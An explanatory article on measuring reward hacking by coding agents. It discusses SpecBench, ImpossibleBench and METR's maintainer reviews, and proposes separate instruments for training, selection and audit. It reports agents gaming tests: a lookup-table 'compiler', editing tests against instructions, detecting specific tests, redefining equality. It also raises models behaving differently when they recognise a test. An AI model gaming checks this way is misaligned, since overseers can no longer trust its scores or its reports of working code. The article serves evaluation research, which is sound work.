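A coding agent can optimize for a proxy by repeatedly running tests and revising its code, without any change to the underlying model. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, May 2026) measures how far this process makes test results diverge from how well the software works. The benchmark has 30 tasks, with reference solutions ranging from about 1,500 lines for a program that reads a common data format to 110,000 for an operating system kernel.

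The agent receives a written specification, starter code and an average of 59 visible tests, each of which checks one feature. An average of 93 held-out tests combine those features. If the task is to build a database, for example, separate visible tests check that it can join two tables, group rows and filter the groups, and a held-out test may require all three in one query. The measure is

reward hacking gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

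Reward hacking means raising the score without doing the task. The specification requires the features to work together, and each reference solution passes both sets of tests. Zhao and colleagues therefore treat any positive gap as reward hacking.

In about 2,000 runs, agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often far fewer of the held-out ones. The 90th-percentile gap between the two pass rates, which only a tenth of runs exceeded, grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference solution. Weaker models had larger gaps. Giving agents more rounds of revision did not reliably reduce the gap and sometimes increased it.

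| Program | Visible tests | Held-out tests | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiler that looks up stored outputs | 97% | 0% | 97 points |
| Real compiler from earlier in the same run | 53% | 43% | 10 points |
| Database with a separate routine for each feature | 100% | 35% | 65 points |
| Compiler developed outside SpecBench | 97.8% | 83.3% | 14.5 points |

The first program was a 2,900-line table of results that the agent had obtained by running the visible test programs through an existing compiler. It did not compile anything itself. The search software ranked candidates by their visible score, so it kept this table over a real compiler of 7,900 lines.

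Deliberate exploits like this were rare. More often, as in the database, each feature worked on its own but the program had no shared structure to connect them. *The Verification Horizon* (2026) limits the term "reward hacking" to cases where an agent actively exploits a weakness in the evaluation. By that definition, most of the failures behind SpecBench's gap would not count.

The gap also includes a difference in difficulty. Suppose an honest but imperfect programmer gets each feature right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The program passes 95% of single-feature tests but only 0.95⁴, or 81%, of tests that need four features, a gap of almost 14 points without any exploitation. Larger programs have more parts that must work together, so the same effect could explain some of why the gap grows with program size. Size predicts the gap only weakly, with an R² of 0.21.

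The last row of the table supports this objection. Claude wrote that compiler under human supervision, and its developers tested it on a different collection of programs, so nobody had tuned it to SpecBench's visible tests. Most of its held-out failures came from accepting invalid programs, an error its original tests had never checked for. Zhao and colleagues count this as hacking of the original tests, but it also shows that a compiler can have a positive gap on SpecBench without being optimized for SpecBench's visible tests.

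Adding harder visible tests that combined features reduced the gap on the SQL database task from 35 points to 9, but harder visible tests increased the gap on the C compiler task by 25 points. Some agents may need only the right feedback, while others can't build what the tests require.

### Tests that an honest program cannot pass

*ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) avoids the problem of difficulty by making the honest score zero. It alters tests from LiveCodeBench and SWE-bench to contradict the written specification. The one-off version changes a single test to expect a wrong value, such as 5 when the specification requires a function to return 4. The conflicting version keeps the correct test and adds one that contradicts it. The researchers told the agents to follow the specification, so any pass is evidence of a shortcut.

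GPT-5, then one of the leading models, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Some agents edited the tests despite instructions not to. Others wrote code that detected a particular test, counted how often a function had run so that it could return different results for the same input, or redefined equality so that every comparison succeeded.

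On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, GPT-5's cheating rate fell from 92% under the loosest instructions to 1% under instructions to stop and report faulty tests. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, letting agents end the task by asking for human help reduced GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9%. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but also lowered scores on the ordinary tasks.

These rates measure what agents do when no honest solution can pass, not how often they take shortcuts on solvable tasks. Some contradictions may have been faulty, since a language model wrote them. For SWE-bench, Zhong and colleagues removed altered tests that either the original solution or an empty change could pass, but they could not check the LiveCodeBench tasks this way because they had no standard solutions for them.

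### Maintainers as graders

SpecBench and ImpossibleBench grade with automatic tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports a study that used human reviewers instead. Four maintainers from three open-source projects reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs), or proposed code changes, that AI models had written for SWE-bench Verified tasks. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each one, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

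Both graders judged the same code changes, so a difference in the items can't explain the gap between them. HumanEval_T changes the problems but keeps the grading, and METR did the reverse. METR's comparison can therefore show that code can pass the tests even when maintainers would reject it, but not whether the models had seen the tasks before.

When maintainers reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, they accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so that a rate of 34% became 50%. The automatic grader's scores were on average 34.9 points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rates before this adjustment and 24.2 points higher (standard error 2.7) after it. Maintainers rejected some changes for style and others because the code did not fix the problem or broke something else.

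The 68% comes from only 47 human changes, so its margin of error is about 13 points. If the true rate were 55%, the model in the example would score 62% instead of 50%, and at 81% it would score 42%. Maintainers mostly reviewed changes that had already passed the tests, and METR counted the others as rejected. This would hide cases where the tests were too strict, a fault that OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise coding evaluations* describes in tests taken from pull requests. METR's small check of failed changes found such a case in one of 27 tasks.

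The models date from 2024 and 2025, and each had only one attempt, so the result measures the grader's leniency toward those models' first drafts. The result does not show that training on tests caused the difference, because METR did not compare the models before and after such training.

### How a held-out test loses its independence

A held-out test can reveal drift during training only while its scores don't influence the model. Using the scores even once to choose which version to release can introduce that influence. For example, a run of 600 steps with a reading every 20 gives developers 30 checkpoints, or saved copies of the model, to choose from. If they release the one with the best held-out score, luck probably inflates that score, as it does the top score on a leaderboard.

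A larger test reduces the effect of luck on the scores, but not the effect of the test's flaws. Suppose a held-out test for compilers never includes an invalid program. Choosing by its score favors compilers that handle valid programs well, even if they accept every invalid one, and adding more valid programs would not correct this.

Using a held-out test as part of the reward exposes it much more than using it to choose a checkpoint. Choosing one of 30 checkpoints reveals at most about 5 bits about the test. Yang and colleagues generated 16 answers to each prompt, so 600 training steps would produce 9,600 scores even with one prompt per step. The model can then learn to exploit a flaw that no developer has noticed. Once it does, the held-out test has become another proxy, even if its questions are still secret.

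### Three instruments, divided by use

Developers can keep some independence by using different instruments to train a model, to choose between versions and to judge the final version. This division suits a limited budget, because the more expensive an instrument is, the less often they can afford to use it. For a coding agent, the three instruments could be as follows.

| | Training | Selection | Final audit |
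|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Supplies the reward | Chooses checkpoints and settings | Estimates the ability of the chosen model |
| Example | Unit tests of single features | Hidden tests that combine features | Blind review by maintainers on new tasks |
| When to use it | Every step | At fixed intervals | Once, after the last choice |
| Who sees the scores | The training program | Developers | Independent evaluators, then developers |
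| When to replace it | Reward rises while the selection score falls, or reviewers find a repeated exploit | Its score exceeds that of a fresh parallel form by more than a preset limit | Developers change the model because of its result |

The audit set should differ from the training and selection sets in method as well as in items, since three sets of similar unit tests would share most of their flaws. If the model fails the audit and the developers fix it, they can't audit it again with the same items. They can move those items to the selection set, and old selection items to the training set. They should never move items in the other direction, because they can't undo the model's exposure to them.

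Replacing the training instrument early can help. Gao and colleagues calculate that using k successive reward models, each trained on fresh feedback, over a total distance d of reinforcement learning would raise the final gold score by βd × ln k. They did not test this formula, which assumes that α and β stay the same for each model. Replacing the models would also leave the regressional loss unchanged. *CARE* (2026) recommends the same approach for lists of criteria, updating them as new exploits appear.

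Developers should check a replacement proxy on the model's best answers as well as its typical ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that a proxy's accuracy among high-quality answers determines how well training works, because optimization moves the model toward those answers. Replacement tests can also be faulty. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined 873 attempts from a coding agent's training data and found that 19.4% passed the tests but behaved differently from the correct fix. When language models wrote new tests to close these gaps, 61.9% of the new tests rejected the correct solution. Running each new test on a known correct solution would catch this error before training begins.

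### Models that recognize a test

All three instruments can fail together if a model recognizes that it is being tested. It may then follow instructions carefully on every held-out item and behave differently in ordinary use. Keeping the items secret does not prevent this, because a model can recognize a test from its format or setting. GPT-5's change from 92% to 1% on ImpossibleBench shows how much behavior can depend on context, although it was a response to open instructions and so is not evidence that the model recognized a test. Evaluators can make test tasks resemble ordinary work and compare the results with records of real use.
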